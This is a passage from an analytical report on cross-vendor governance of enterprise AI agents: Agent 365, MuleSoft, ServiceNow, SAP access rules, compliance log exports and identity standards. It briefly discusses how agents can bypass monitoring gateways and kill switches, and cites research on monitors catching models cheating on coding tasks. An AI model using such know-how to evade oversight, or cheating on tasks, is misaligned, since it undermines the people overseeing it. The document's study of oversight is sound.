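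That result depends on the formula for evidence, which lets enough monitoring make up for any lack of auditability. Varian's weakest-link model often describes the insurer's joined log better. If C's vendor records only what it must, monitoring beyond that point finds nothing more, however cheap it is. The vendor's minimum would then limit what every seller could deliver.

### What a model with several vendors would need

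Burnat and Davidson's model covers one vendor and one period, and everyone in it knows the risk. Its numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. Over several periods, a vendor might do more to protect its reputation, or customers might come to accept the paperwork as enough. The switching cost is also fixed in the model, but in practice it depends on competition and on how vendors design their products.

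A version for the insurer would need assumptions about how the three vendors' mitigation combines and who pays when a fault crosses platforms. Suppose the vendors split the penalty equally and the other figures stay the same. If their mitigation is additive, each needs to supply only 0.2, and an audit level of 0.42 still removes the harm. If the least careful vendor's mitigation determines how far harm falls, each must supply 0.6 while facing a third of the penalty, and removing the harm takes an audit level of 1.62, almost four times as high.

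The model would also need a term for harm that occurs even when every platform works as designed, and a formula for evidence that depends on every vendor's logs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that governing interacting agents requires information about the whole system, which no single company can obtain. The model would have to include a separate price and liability for the independent supplier that combines the logs, and a switching cost for its customers.

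Adding a second company can even reverse the effect of a safety rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the maker of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Rules that applied only to the insurer might similarly let its vendors do less for safety, though the insurer's position differs from the specialist's.

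Having several vendors could change their incentives to keep auditable records. A lone vendor gains nothing from logging more than the minimum, because better records can only count against it. With three vendors, good records could also clear one of them and shift the blame to the others. Whether this would lead vendors to log more would depend on who bears the loss when the records are unclear. Poor logs protect every vendor if an injured outsider has to prove which one was at fault, but if a vendor without good records has to pay, each has reason to log more than the minimum.

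## How far platforms' own products control rivals' agents

If platform vendors profit from extending their controls to rivals' agents without making those controls portable, their control planes should by now cover agents on rival platforms, and customers should find it hard to move their rules, logs and agent identities to another supplier. Microsoft's Agent 365 is a good test case because Microsoft documents it in detail and competes with many of the platforms that Agent 365 connects to.

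Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365 in November 2025 as a control plane for agents from its own platforms, open-source frameworks and other companies' platforms. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026. By 17 November, according to Microsoft (2026), customers had registered more than 50 million agents, including Microsoft's own. Documents like these show what a product offers but are poor evidence of how well it works.

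Suppose the insurer's platform A is Microsoft's, platform B is Salesforce's Agentforce, and platform C is Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models and agents. The insurer buys Agent 365 to oversee all three.

### Control over Microsoft's own agents

The agent on A needs no setup. Agents that a company builds with Foundry, Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, Microsoft's main tools for building agents, join Agent 365 automatically, according to Microsoft's guide to connecting other agents. Administrators can then use a central registry to see each agent's owner, permissions, tools and usage, choose who may use it, and block the agent or particular tools, according to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026).

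Entra, Microsoft's service for managing logins and access rights, checks an agent's requests for access against the company's policies and can refuse them if the agent seems compromised. In May, these checks were generally available only for agents that act on an employee's behalf, and were still in preview for agents with their own access, such as one that processes claims overnight. Microsoft was also previewing a feature that blocks suspicious actions while an agent is running.

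Microsoft's controls have gaps even for its own agents. Its instructions for administrators cover deletion only for agents made with Agent Builder. Blocking an agent made with Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot. If the insurer's website also calls that agent, the block presumably doesn't stop those calls. Microsoft's product page describes automatic rules that block risky agents or retire inactive ones, but at launch the standard rules only deployed Microsoft's agents and found new owners for some ownerless ones.

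### Listing and reading rivals' agents

The insurer has to connect platforms B and C before Agent 365 can list their agents. At launch, Microsoft offered these connections only for Amazon and Google, in preview. By June it had added Salesforce and Databricks, a data platform. In November it was extending Entra identities to agents on 11 outside platforms, including Salesforce, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, SAP and ServiceNow, and expected to finish in December.

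According to Microsoft's June documentation for this feature, registry sync, the insurer creates an account in its own Amazon system, gives it permission to list and inspect agents, and enters the account's key in Agent 365. Amazon has to offer the interface, but Microsoft uses it with the customer's permission. At that time, an administrator had to press a button to update the list, because scheduled updates were due in a later release. The list would not have included agents built on Bedrock after the last update.

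These keys grant more than read access. The Amazon permissions include running and deleting agents. Google's connection needs an administrator role or a narrower custom role that includes deletion, and Databricks' needs administrator access to the workspace. Anyone who stole the keys could therefore delete the insurer's agents on several platforms. Microsoft's November update reduces that risk by letting customers make some connections without storing a key.

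Pozin and Baroudi warn that some platforms supply only some of the registry's fields, so it shows less about agents from those platforms. By November, Agent 365 could also show what agents on some outside platforms were asked, what they did, which tools and other agents they called, and whether they succeeded. With such records from B and C, the insurer's staff could find both windscreen payments in one place, though they would still have to match the two claims.

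Developers can also connect an agent to Agent 365 by adding Microsoft's software kit to the agent. Microsoft says this works with agents built with OpenAI's or Anthropic's kits and hosted on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, noted that developers needed Microsoft's kit to build agents that worked with Agent 365. The kit puts Microsoft's components inside the agent, which adds to the work of leaving. Microsoft now offers connections for whole platforms that need no changes to an agent's code, so fewer customers should face that extra work.

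Microsoft also lists 23 partners, from Canva to Zendesk, whose agents it can register and observe, though it marks five as coming soon. Most of the 23 sell particular agents rather than general platforms, so their inclusion is weak evidence of how Microsoft treats rivals. One of the five is Egnyte, whose agent Microsoft described as fully configured when it launched Agent 365, so either the list or the announcement is wrong or out of date.

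### Restricting and stopping rivals' agents

In May, Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* said that administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Microsoft added deletion first. The permissions required in its June documentation cover deleting agents on both platforms, but not pausing them.

Deletion is a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency. If the insurer deletes the payment agent after a suspicious payment that turns out to be correct, someone has to rebuild the agent. Staff may therefore hesitate, and more payments can go out while they decide. An investigator may also want the agent's settings, which the deletion may have removed.

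With Entra identities, the insurer can revoke an agent's access without deleting the agent, but only the access that the agent gets through Entra. Suppose the payment agent reads policy documents stored with Microsoft and sends orders to the bank with a key kept on Amazon's platform. Revoking its Entra access would cut it off from the documents, but the bank would still accept its orders. To stop the payments, the insurer would have to withdraw the bank key or act on Amazon's platform.

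Restricting single actions has a similar limit. At launch, Microsoft's network controls, which can block risky websites and file transfers, covered Copilot Studio agents and agents on employees' devices, but not agents running in Amazon's cloud. A rule such as "pay once per loss" is harder still to enforce, because it needs a check at the moment of payment. The policies Microsoft describes for access, data and tools can keep an agent out of the payment system altogether, but they don't distinguish a first payment from a second.

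Microsoft has much more power over rivals' agents on Windows computers. Its May announcement described how administrators could find copies of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own devices, and block common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to extend this to Anthropic's Claude Code, and to let its Defender software stop coding agents during a harmful action. Microsoft doesn't need access from Anthropic to do this because it makes the operating system. The central page for these controls was still in preview in August, according to Microsoft (2026).

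### What Agent 365 costs

At launch, Agent 365 cost $15 per user per month on its own, and Microsoft also included it in the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Each licence covers a person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. An insurer with 300 such people would pay $54,000 a year for standalone licences, whether it connected one rival platform or eleven.

Some functions cost extra. eGroup's *What Microsoft Agent 365 Actually Does For Custom Agents (Claude)*, a consultancy's guide, explains that some governance actions draw on a pool of computing units. Microsoft's E5 subscription includes 400 units per 1,000 users, up to 10,000. Exceeding the limit slows the service without cutting it off, so if many agents misbehaved at once, some controls might slow down when the insurer most needed them. A preview connector that brings data from Anthropic's Claude Enterprise into Microsoft's compliance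 software is also pay-as-you-go.

The per-user price makes it harder for independent suppliers to compete. Once the insurer has paid for Agent 365, or has bought E7 for other reasons, listing another platform's agents in Agent 365 adds little or nothing to its bill. An independent supplier then has to sell something Agent 365 lacks, such as a check at the moment of payment.

### Salesforce's gateway

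MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration software company, places its controls between agents and the tools, models and data they use. Its gateway can check who is calling, limit how often an agent calls, filter inputs and outputs, and log the exchange. The gateway treats every agent the same way, since a call from Agentforce looks much like one from Bedrock. MuleSoft's discovery software also lists agents on Agentforce, Bedrock AgentCore (Amazon's newer agent service), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Google's Vertex AI.

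If the payment agent's orders passed through this gateway, the insurer could refuse them before any money moved, though the agent would keep running. The main weakness is that agents can bypass the gateway. MuleSoft acknowledges that this happens when agents call a model directly, and that those calls leave no record in the gateway's central view. Payment orders sent directly to the bank would bypass it in the same way. To prevent this, the insurer would have to change its own systems so that the bank accepted orders only from the gateway, and no console can make that change for it.

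| Function | Agent 365: Microsoft's agents | Agent 365: agents on rival platforms | MuleSoft: any vendor's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Automatic for its main tools | After the customer connects the platform; detail varies | Lists agents on four platforms |
| Identity and permissions | Entra identities and access reviews | Entra identities in preview, due on 11 platforms in December 2026 | Can pass on the identity of the person an agent acts for |
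| Telemetry | Activity records, audit and legal search | Activity records on some platforms | Calls that pass through the gateway |
| Policy enforcement | Limits on access, data and tools | Limits on access that goes through Entra | Can limit, filter or refuse calls through the gateway |
| Stopping | Block or delete, with gaps for some tools | Delete where the platform allows it; revoke Entra access; start and stop promised in May 2026 | Can refuse calls; the agent itself keeps running |

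The table leaves out local agents, which Microsoft can block on Windows devices. Microsoft's reach over rivals' cloud agents is strongest for inventory and weakest for enforcing rules and stopping agents.

### ServiceNow and its alliance

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower is harder to assess function by function. Gillin (2026), in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, reported new controls in October. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*, reports that ServiceNow describes containment as a graduated response that depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process the agent supports. For the insurer, that might mean sending payments above $500 to a person before resorting to halting all payments. It is unclear how far such responses work on agents outside ServiceNow.

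ServiceNow is relying on partners to extend its reach. Its alliance, announced on 28 October 2026, has 11 founding members, according to Frontier: Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, HiddenLayer, Kong, NVIDIA, Okta, OpenAI, Stripe, WitnessAI and Zenity. ServiceNow plans to test and certify partners' products and sell them jointly. Kong (2026), which sells software for managing connections between systems, has confirmed its membership. But Frontier points out that the announcements don't show that every integration is on sale or that every partner's product has been certified.

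Three of the members, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI, are also on Microsoft's list of connected platforms, as is ServiceNow. So these vendors are willing to work with more than one outside control plane, which fits the argument that a vendor loses sales if a customer's main console can't supervise its agents. OpenAI may also have had a more direct reason to join. On the day the alliance launched, OpenAI announced that ServiceNow would put more OpenAI models and agents into its products, and that ServiceNow's workflows would become available in ChatGPT. Access to ServiceNow's customers may be worth more to OpenAI than anything it loses by admitting ServiceNow's console.

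Microsoft, Google and Salesforce, which compete with ServiceNow to sell control planes, are not founding members of the alliance. It is only weeks old, so their absence is weak evidence that they refused to join.

### Control in the other direction

A one-way strategy would also require Microsoft to keep outside consoles away from its own agents, but the evidence goes against this prediction. MuleSoft can list Copilot Studio agents even though its owner, Salesforce, competes with Microsoft. Rencore, an independent supplier, can go beyond listing agents. Its *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* includes a "kill switch" that uses Microsoft's interface to disable an agent blueprint, the template from which a company creates agent identities. *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365*, also from Rencore, adds that deleting a blueprint also deletes the identities made from it, and advises disabling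 the blueprint first if it might still be in use.

In this respect, Microsoft gives outsiders a better way to stop its agents than its own June connections had for stopping Amazon's and Google's. Disabling an identity can be reversed, unlike deleting an agent. Rencore doesn't sell a rival agent platform, but it uses an ordinary interface that a rival could probably use with the customer's permission. However, the kill switch depends on Entra, so a customer that relies on it remains tied to Microsoft's directory.

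It is unclear how well the consoles of Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can control rivals' agents. MuleSoft argues that each large cloud provider fully governs its own agents but treats others as "second-class citizens", with only partial visibility into them. MuleSoft sells an alternative, so its claim needs checking against each provider's products. In its review of agent controls, Frontier rightly treats a lack of public evidence as an uncertainty to resolve, not as proof that a function is missing. The finding that vendors sell products that reach rivals' agents therefore rests mainly on evidence about Microsoft and Salesforce.

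### What a buyer can take away

If the insurer wanted to replace Agent 365 with another supplier's control plane, it would need to move its policies, logs and agents' identities.

Policies would be the hardest to reuse. Pozin and Baroudi explain that Agent 365's policy templates group settings from Entra, SharePoint and two Microsoft security products, Purview and Defender. Even if the insurer copied every setting, another supplier's software could apply them only if it had equivalent functions and someone translated them. MuleSoft makes the same point about the big clouds generally, arguing that an access policy for Bedrock has no direct equivalent in Microsoft's system.

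MuleSoft says its policies are portable, by which it means that a customer can move an agent to another cloud without rewriting them. This is one of its seven tests for choosing a control plane. None of the seven covers moving the policies to a competitor's gateway, so a customer could easily move its agents off Amazon's cloud and still find it hard to replace MuleSoft.

Logs are somewhat easier to transfer. Administrators can export the registry to an Excel spreadsheet, which a new supplier could use as a starting inventory, and activity data on individual agents. The activity data that Pozin and Baroudi describe consists of measures such as sessions and active users, which would help the insurer see how much its agents did. To investigate the double payment, the insurer would need a record of each step and how the steps were linked, and it isn't clear that the export includes these. MuleSoft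 adds that logs in Amazon's format need custom conversion before Microsoft's monitoring software can use them.

Agent identities can't be moved like files, because they are useful only in the systems that accept them. Rencore's product can disable or delete them, but they are kept in Microsoft's directory. If the insurer had 12 agents that each used five systems through Entra, it would have to recreate 60 access rights to move their identities elsewhere. Agents on B and C could still do some work with whatever credentials Salesforce and Amazon gave them, but the insurer would lose the shared identity that let it supervise them together.

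Agent 365's design could make others depend on Microsoft. Microsoft's Passport login service carried the same risk, but few outside websites adopted it and the dependence never became widespread. Each rival platform that Microsoft connects brings more agents under identities that Microsoft issues, which is useful to the insurer but also makes Agent 365 harder to leave.

### Why the gaps exist

Agent 365 more likely lacked a pause button for Bedrock agents because of technical difficulty than because Microsoft was protecting lock-in or Amazon refused to allow one. Many hosted agents run only when something calls them, so to pause one, a console may have to block its callers or remove its permissions, and each platform handles these differently. The product was also only a month old in June, and Microsoft had said the function was coming. Protecting lock-in doesn't explain the gap, since Microsoft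 would have more to sell if it could pause Bedrock agents. A refusal by Amazon is unconvincing because Amazon already lets a customer's outside software delete agents, which is a more drastic power.

The gaps in Microsoft's control over its own agents support this reading. Its console can't fully block an agent made with its own Foundry, even though no rival is involved and Microsoft gains nothing from the failure. Microsoft's products come from different teams and handle agents differently, and the same problem is bound to be worse across companies.

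Uneven telemetry has a simpler explanation, because Microsoft can show only what the other platform records and shares. That platform's vendor decides how much of the recorded data to share.

The missing check at the moment of payment is harder to explain. MuleSoft's gateway shows that a vendor can restrict calls from any platform if the customer routes them through one point, so the obstacle isn't purely technical. Microsoft may not have got to it yet, or may expect other companies to supply it. Its November setup guide covers connecting outside gateways to Agent 365, which suggests Microsoft is at least willing to work with them.

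Strategy becomes a more plausible explanation for poor portability. For policies, another explanation is that the industry has no common format into which Microsoft could export them, but a vendor that gains from lock-in has little reason to help create one. The November updates that make connections easier (guided setup, fewer stored keys and automatic identities) all help customers bring agents into Agent 365. A young product needs such features whatever its maker's long-term plans, so they don't prove that Microsoft intends to lock customers in.

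Microsoft had more of a choice about identity. It could have built its registry around the identities that agents already had on their home platforms, but it issues each connected agent a new one in Entra. This makes good engineering sense, because a single kind of identity lets the insurer apply one set of access policies to every agent. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to do it, and the design would look the same whichever reason motivated it.

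Logs would be a clearer test. Microsoft already holds the activity records it displays, so it could export them in full without a rival's cooperation or a shared language for rules. Security and privacy would justify some limits, but the records describe the customer's own agents. If customers still can't export complete, linked records after Agent 365 has been on sale for two or three years, the product's newness will no longer be a good excuse.

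## Whether platforms give outside monitors the access they need

An outside monitor needs much the same records as a customer changing suppliers, but continuously and soon after each event. To prevent a fault, it must also be able to block actions. Platform vendors control both kinds of access through their APIs (the interfaces through which one program reads from or acts on another), prices and contract terms. Since 2025, several vendors have tightened those terms for outside AI products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have opened more of their records to monitors.

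### Salesforce's limits on Slack data

On 29 May 2025, Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed the terms on which outside software can read its messages. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new installations of apps sold outside its app store, the Marketplace, can request a channel's history once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time. Apps that customers build for themselves can still make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, which allows over 3,000 times as many messages per minute. Marketplace apps kept their higher limits. Listing an app in the Marketplace is free but requires a security review.

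A monitoring firm could avoid the low limit by joining the Marketplace, but the new contract terms apply to Marketplace apps too. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the terms ban bulk exports, lasting copies and indexes, and the use of the data in large language models. Glean, which sells AI search across a company's software, could therefore no longer store Slack data for long, as Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) explains. Glean told its customers that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data", according to CX Today's *Salesforce blocks competitors from using Slack data*.

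Slack's stated reason was that bulk copies can expose sensitive messages and undermine its access rules. For example, someone removed from a private channel might still find the channel's messages in an outside index. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced a search interface instead, available at first only to approved partners. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, apps can use the interface to look up messages without storing them, and can pass the results to a language model.

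A monitor that can search messages but not store them can still do some of its work. If the insurer's agents posted every payment in Slack, a monitor could search for an earlier payment on the same policy. But it couldn't build a baseline of normal behaviour or recover a message that someone had deleted.

Slack gives some outside monitors separate access through its Discovery API, which it reserves for security and compliance. According to Slack's guide, approved partners can use the API to copy messages into outside archives for legal searches or to scan them for leaks of confidential information. In October 2025, Slack also added terms on temporary caching and storage required by law (Slack, 2025).

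Slack lets compliance firms make the kind of copies it denies to Glean. Compliance may be a better reason to accept the risk of a copy, but a compliance archive also competes less with Salesforce's AI products than Glean does. A cross-platform agent monitor falls between the two because it has a security purpose but, if a rival agent vendor sells it, may also help customers move their agents to that rival.

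### Fees and bans for outside agents

Salesforce has also tightened access to the customer records on its main platform. Morgan (2025) reports in *Fivetran vs. Salesforce Dispute* that Salesforce told Fivetran, which copies data between companies' systems, to connect through its partner marketplace or risk losing access. Fivetran refused and said the demand was commercially motivated. Salesforce replied that it had audited outside apps after a series of attacks and found partners operating outside its programme. The theft through Drift in August 2025 shows that outside apps did pose a security risk.

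However, security does not easily explain the fees. Salesforce changed its connector prices in 2025 for the first time since 2016. According to Morgan, one software executive said Salesforce had demanded eight times more than before, and the executive's company agreed because its product depended on the data.

In April 2026, SAP, whose software runs companies' finances and supply chains, banned outside AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" from using its interfaces, except through routes it endorses (SAP, 2026). It also restricted large-scale data extraction in the same way and forbade customers from bypassing its controls with proxies or gateways. SAP would probably still allow a simple program that reads a fixed set of records, but a guardian agent that chose which records to check would need an endorsed route.

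Färbinger's *SAP API Disruption* (2026) reports that the German-speaking SAP user group called the restrictions unacceptable. SAP (2026) defends them on security grounds and because agents send bursts of requests that its older interfaces can't absorb. Chief executive Christian Klein said that SAP has to slow an interface down when millions of calls arrive, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. That concern is reasonable, but a cap on calls would address it regardless of who made the agent. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that SAP gave no figure for "large-scale" extraction.

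Accounts differ on how restrictive SAP's endorsed routes are. SAP says customers can use any AI platform that connects through the shared protocols A2A and MCP. Forrester writes that agents from Microsoft or Salesforce can reach SAP data only through Joule, one of SAP's own agents. Forrester may overstate the restriction, because SAP's slides list a design for outside access through MCP. SAP controls the gateways in either case. It made exchanges between agents free until the end of 2026, but had not disclosed its 2027 prices when Forrester wrote in May.

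SAP offers to oversee other vendors' agents. Its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said in October that its agent hub could discover agents from SAP and elsewhere and help customers make them compliant, according to Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*. Herzig also said that SAP's gateway gave outside agents "full interoperability". SAP can therefore list a rival's agents while deciding how they may enter its system, an arrangement close to a one-way connector.

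Salesforce has shown a possible way around SAP's ban. In a demonstration described in Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Salesforce agent entered suppliers into SAP through the ordinary user interface. Salesforce argued that this broke no rule because the agent didn't call the protected interfaces directly, but experts disagreed. An outside monitor could try the same method, but it would run the same risk of a dispute with SAP.

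In May 2026, ServiceNow announced that outside agents would have to go through a new layer called Action Fabric, and that customers would pay for each operation. PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) quotes a JPMorgan analyst who called this effectively a tax on using outside agents with data that customers already keep in ServiceNow. But ServiceNow also authenticates, audits and monitors those agents, according to Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026), so the charge pays for some oversight as well as access.

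Other vendors have similar plans. Workday charges credits for work agents do through its gateway, according to GSPANN's *A new tollbooth on enterprise AI interoperability*. In May 2026, Salesforce executives presented agents' access to Salesforce data as a new source of revenue (CIO, 2026).

Charges like these could make independent oversight expensive. If an agent performs 10,000 paid operations a month and a monitor makes one paid lookup to check each one, the total doubles. Caps on requests can also restrict oversight. Datadog, a monitoring company, limits outside agents to 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, but allows exceptions, according to PYMNTS. A monitor that made 5,000 requests every day would reach the monthly limit in ten days.

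Some charges for data access are fair. Semafor's *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* notes that an analyst with agents can run far more queries than before, and that financial data companies have no standard way to charge for those queries yet. Their data is expensive to collect. An agent's log, by contrast, comes from the customer's own activity, and the platform mainly has to store and send it.

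### What OpenAI and Anthropic export

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their records easier for monitors to read. In December 2025, OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* introduced a platform for exporting logs, including new ones for its coding agent, Codex. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, says it can collect events from the platform including tool calls, agent runs and requests to connected apps. Anthropic offers an equivalent, the Compliance API, and invites makers of security and compliance products to apply to its integration programme.

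| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Enterprise and Edu customers | Enterprise and Claude Platform customers |
| Delay | Minutes | Within one minute for activity events |
| Retention | 30 days | Six years for activity events; other periods for content |
| Agent activity | Prompts, responses, tool calls and runs | Prompts, responses and tool calls in Cowork and Claude Code, in beta |
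| A notable gap | Codex use without a ChatGPT login | Prompts and responses sent through the Claude API |

OpenAI's retention period, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs*, and Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform* both report, could hamper an investigation. If a customer resubmitted the windscreen claim six weeks later, the original steps would be missing unless the insurer had exported them in time. Anthropic keeps events for much longer, according to its *Query the Activity Feed*. But on the Claude Platform, logging starts only when the customer has the API enabled, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, so an insurer that waits until after an incident can't recover earlier events.

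The gap in coverage that Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes matters less than it may seem, because a company that builds an agent on the Claude API sends the prompts and receives the responses itself, so it can keep its own record. A company that uses a ready-made agent depends much more on the vendor's export.

Monitoring can also arrive later than the product it covers. Anthropic left its workplace agent Cowork out of the audit logs and the Compliance API during the preview, according to CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*. Customers could export telemetry, but Anthropic warned that this did not replace audit logs. Anthropic has since added Cowork transcripts to the API.

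Both labs offer exports of workplace activity only on certain plans, much as software companies have often limited single sign-on to expensive ones. A small insurer on a cheaper plan may therefore have worse records than a large one, even if its agents handle equally sensitive claims. The labs have a good commercial reason to offer the exports to large customers, because a bank might refuse to use an agent it couldn't audit.

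### Blocking an action before it happens

A log that arrives within a minute can still be too late to stop a payment. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* says customers can use the imported records to observe activity but not block it in real time. Speakeasy sells the control plane that MoonPay uses, so it would have reason to offer blocking through these logs if it could.

Coding agents give outsiders more power. Claude Code and Codex both run a customer's hooks automatically, and a hook that runs before an action can block it. An independent supplier can write the hook, and the customer can install it without asking the lab.

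Microsoft has offered something similar for business agents. In September 2025, it previewed an interface that sends each tool call from a Copilot Studio agent to an outside security product for approval. If the product did not reply within one second, the agent went ahead. One second is enough to check a prepared list of recent claims, but perhaps not to query several platforms. The monitor would therefore need its own copies of other platforms' records, which terms like Slack's restrict.

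The check also has to run on the same platform as the action it is meant to stop. The insurer's paying agent runs on Amazon's Bedrock, so a hook in Microsoft's software could stop the agent there from passing on a duplicate claim but could not hold the payment.

### Reasoning that customers can't read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and labs often give customers only a summary of it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first such model, in September 2024, it named "competitive advantage" as one reason for withholding the full text. A rival could use that text to train its own model. OpenAI also cited user experience and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. It argued that monitoring works only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and that users shouldn't see the unfiltered reasoning.

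In May 2025, Anthropic began providing summaries of its Claude 4 models' reasoning instead of the full text. It said this was to prevent misuse, and customers who needed the full text could ask its sales team for access.

Monitors lose useful evidence when they can't read the full text of a model's reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could be far better at catching cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. In the windscreen case, the reasoning might show that the agent on B noticed the earlier claim and opened a second one anyway. The log would show only the new claim number, and a summary might leave out the sentence about the earlier claim. Monitors would still need the log, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its decision.

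OpenAI's safety argument is a good reason to hide raw reasoning from ordinary users, but a weaker reason to hide it from a few monitors bound by contract. The competitive argument applies to these monitors too, because the text could leak to a rival. A lab could address both concerns by running an outside supplier's monitoring software on its own servers and sending back only the alerts, though the supplier would depend on the lab to run the software properly.

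### Telling a safety reason from a competitive one

Access limits meant for safety should depend on what an outside product does, such as how many calls it makes or how it stores data, while limits meant to hold back competitors will depend more on who makes the product. The clearest sign that a vendor is holding back competitors would be that it exempts its own monitoring product from a limit it places on similar outside products.

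A vendor's own monitor may pose less risk than an outside one because it may read records without copying them to another company's servers. A better test of favoritism than unequal access alone is whether the vendor would give an outside monitor the same access at the same price if it accepted the same security review, call limits and storage rules.

SAP comes closest to failing this test, though the case involves working agents rather than monitors. UC Today's *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* reports that SAP approved its own Joule agents but not the connectors that partners had built for Microsoft's and Salesforce's assistants. Identical calls put the same load on SAP's system whichever agent makes them. SAP can manage Joule's traffic directly, but its gateways may give it similar control over outside agents. If SAP's 2027 prices are much higher for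 outside agents than for Joule agents making the same calls, load will not explain the difference.

Some contracts openly restrict competition. SAP's policy bans using its interfaces for competitive analysis, and Slack (2022) already barred outsiders from using its interfaces to copy or compete with Slack. Datadog similarly bans building competing products and, according to Tunguz (2026), deactivated the accounts of Deductive AI, a rival monitoring startup. Such terms can prevent copying of a product's design without stopping customers from sharing their own records, so the terms' effect depends on how vendors enforce them.

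Fees are harder to interpret. Paying Salesforce more doesn't make an app safer, although a fee can cover the cost of reviewing the app and serving its requests. A vendor might also charge every outsider that will pay, simply to raise revenue. The reported eightfold increase would be evidence that Salesforce wants to weaken rivals only if similar apps that didn't compete with it paid less, which may be hard to check because Salesforce negotiates some prices case by case.

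OpenAI's withholding of its models' reasoning is the clearest case of a competitive motive, because OpenAI itself named competition as a reason. OpenAI can also monitor text that outside suppliers can't see. However, it also gave a safety reason, and the restriction applies to all customers, not just those who use a rival's monitor.

None of these cases shows a platform vendor exempting its own monitoring product from a limit it places on outside monitors. Such an exemption could exist without outsiders noticing, since vendors have little reason to publish the fees and read limits that apply to their own products. ServiceNow would be a good vendor to test because it sells both Action Fabric and the AI Control Tower. A customer could run the same check through the Control Tower and a rival's console, then compare the records each received and the operations billed for each.

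## Who supplied identity management across vendors

Companies faced an earlier version of this problem when their employees began using software from many vendors. Identity management is how a company establishes who someone is and grants or removes their access to systems. Suppose an employee of the insurer uses Microsoft for email, Salesforce for customer records and a small supplier's application for repairs. If each system keeps its own accounts, the employee needs three passwords, and someone has to remember to close all three accounts when the employee leaves. Single sign-on replaces the three logins with one that the insurer controls.

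Agents need much the same controls, which again require every software vendor to cooperate. The main difference is that a sign-on service controls access but records little of what happens afterwards. It could verify the agent's identity and still let it pay for the same windscreen twice. The history of identity management is therefore better evidence about identity, permissions and stopping agents than about combining logs or checking individual payments.

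### From Passport to shared standards

Microsoft launched its Passport login service in 1999. In September 2001, Microsoft's rival Sun Microsystems and about 30 other companies founded the Liberty Alliance to develop an alternative. Several founders, such as United Airlines, General Motors and Nokia, were potential buyers of login software rather than sellers, and they didn't want to depend on a single supplier. In Liberty's design, each company kept its own accounts, and customers could link them so that one company would accept a login made at another.

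Few websites took up Passport, and eBay, one of its best-known users, dropped it in early 2005. That March, the standards body OASIS approved version 2.0 of SAML, a format for login messages that built on Liberty's work. A SAML login has four steps:

1. An employee opens the repairs application, which sends the employee's browser to the insurer's sign-on service.
2. The service checks the employee's password and usually a second factor, such as a prompt on a phone.
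3. The service sends back a signed statement of who the employee is, which expires within minutes.
4. The application checks the signature and lets the employee in, without ever seeing the password.

OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation launched in 2014, does the same job but suits mobile apps better. SCIM, which became an internet standard in 2015, lets a sign-on service create, change and remove accounts in other vendors' applications.

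Shared formats reduce the work of connecting sign-on services to applications. Suppose 10 companies sell sign-on services and 500 sell applications. Linking every pair separately would take 5,000 connectors, but if every company supports one standard, 510 implementations are enough. A new sign-on service could then work with all 500 applications from its first day. In practice, applications implement the standards differently, so sign-on companies still maintain large catalogues of tested connections.

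Microsoft was slow to accept SAML 2.0. It backed a competing format, WS-Federation, and added SAML 2.0 to its sign-on server only in 2010. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that sellers with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, since most large companies already kept their staff accounts in Microsoft's directory. But Microsoft later helped write OpenID Connect, whose core specification has five authors, from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce, the independent supplier Ping Identity and Nomura Research Institute. By then employees were using many cloud applications that Microsoft didn't make, and a directory that couldn't log them in would have been less useful to customers. The view that vendors hold back controls therefore explains Microsoft's delay over SAML 2.0 better than its later work on a shared standard.

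The standards let a sign-on service work with many vendors' applications but did less to help customers switch services. If the insurer changes its sign-on service, an administrator can change a few settings in each application so that it trusts the new one. But employees have to register their phones again, and staff have to rewrite the rules about who may log in from where. A standard format for access rules, XACML, has existed since 2003, but few cloud applications adopted it. So a common format for agent policies might not make them portable either, unless the products on both sides can read and apply it.

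### Okta's business and Microsoft's

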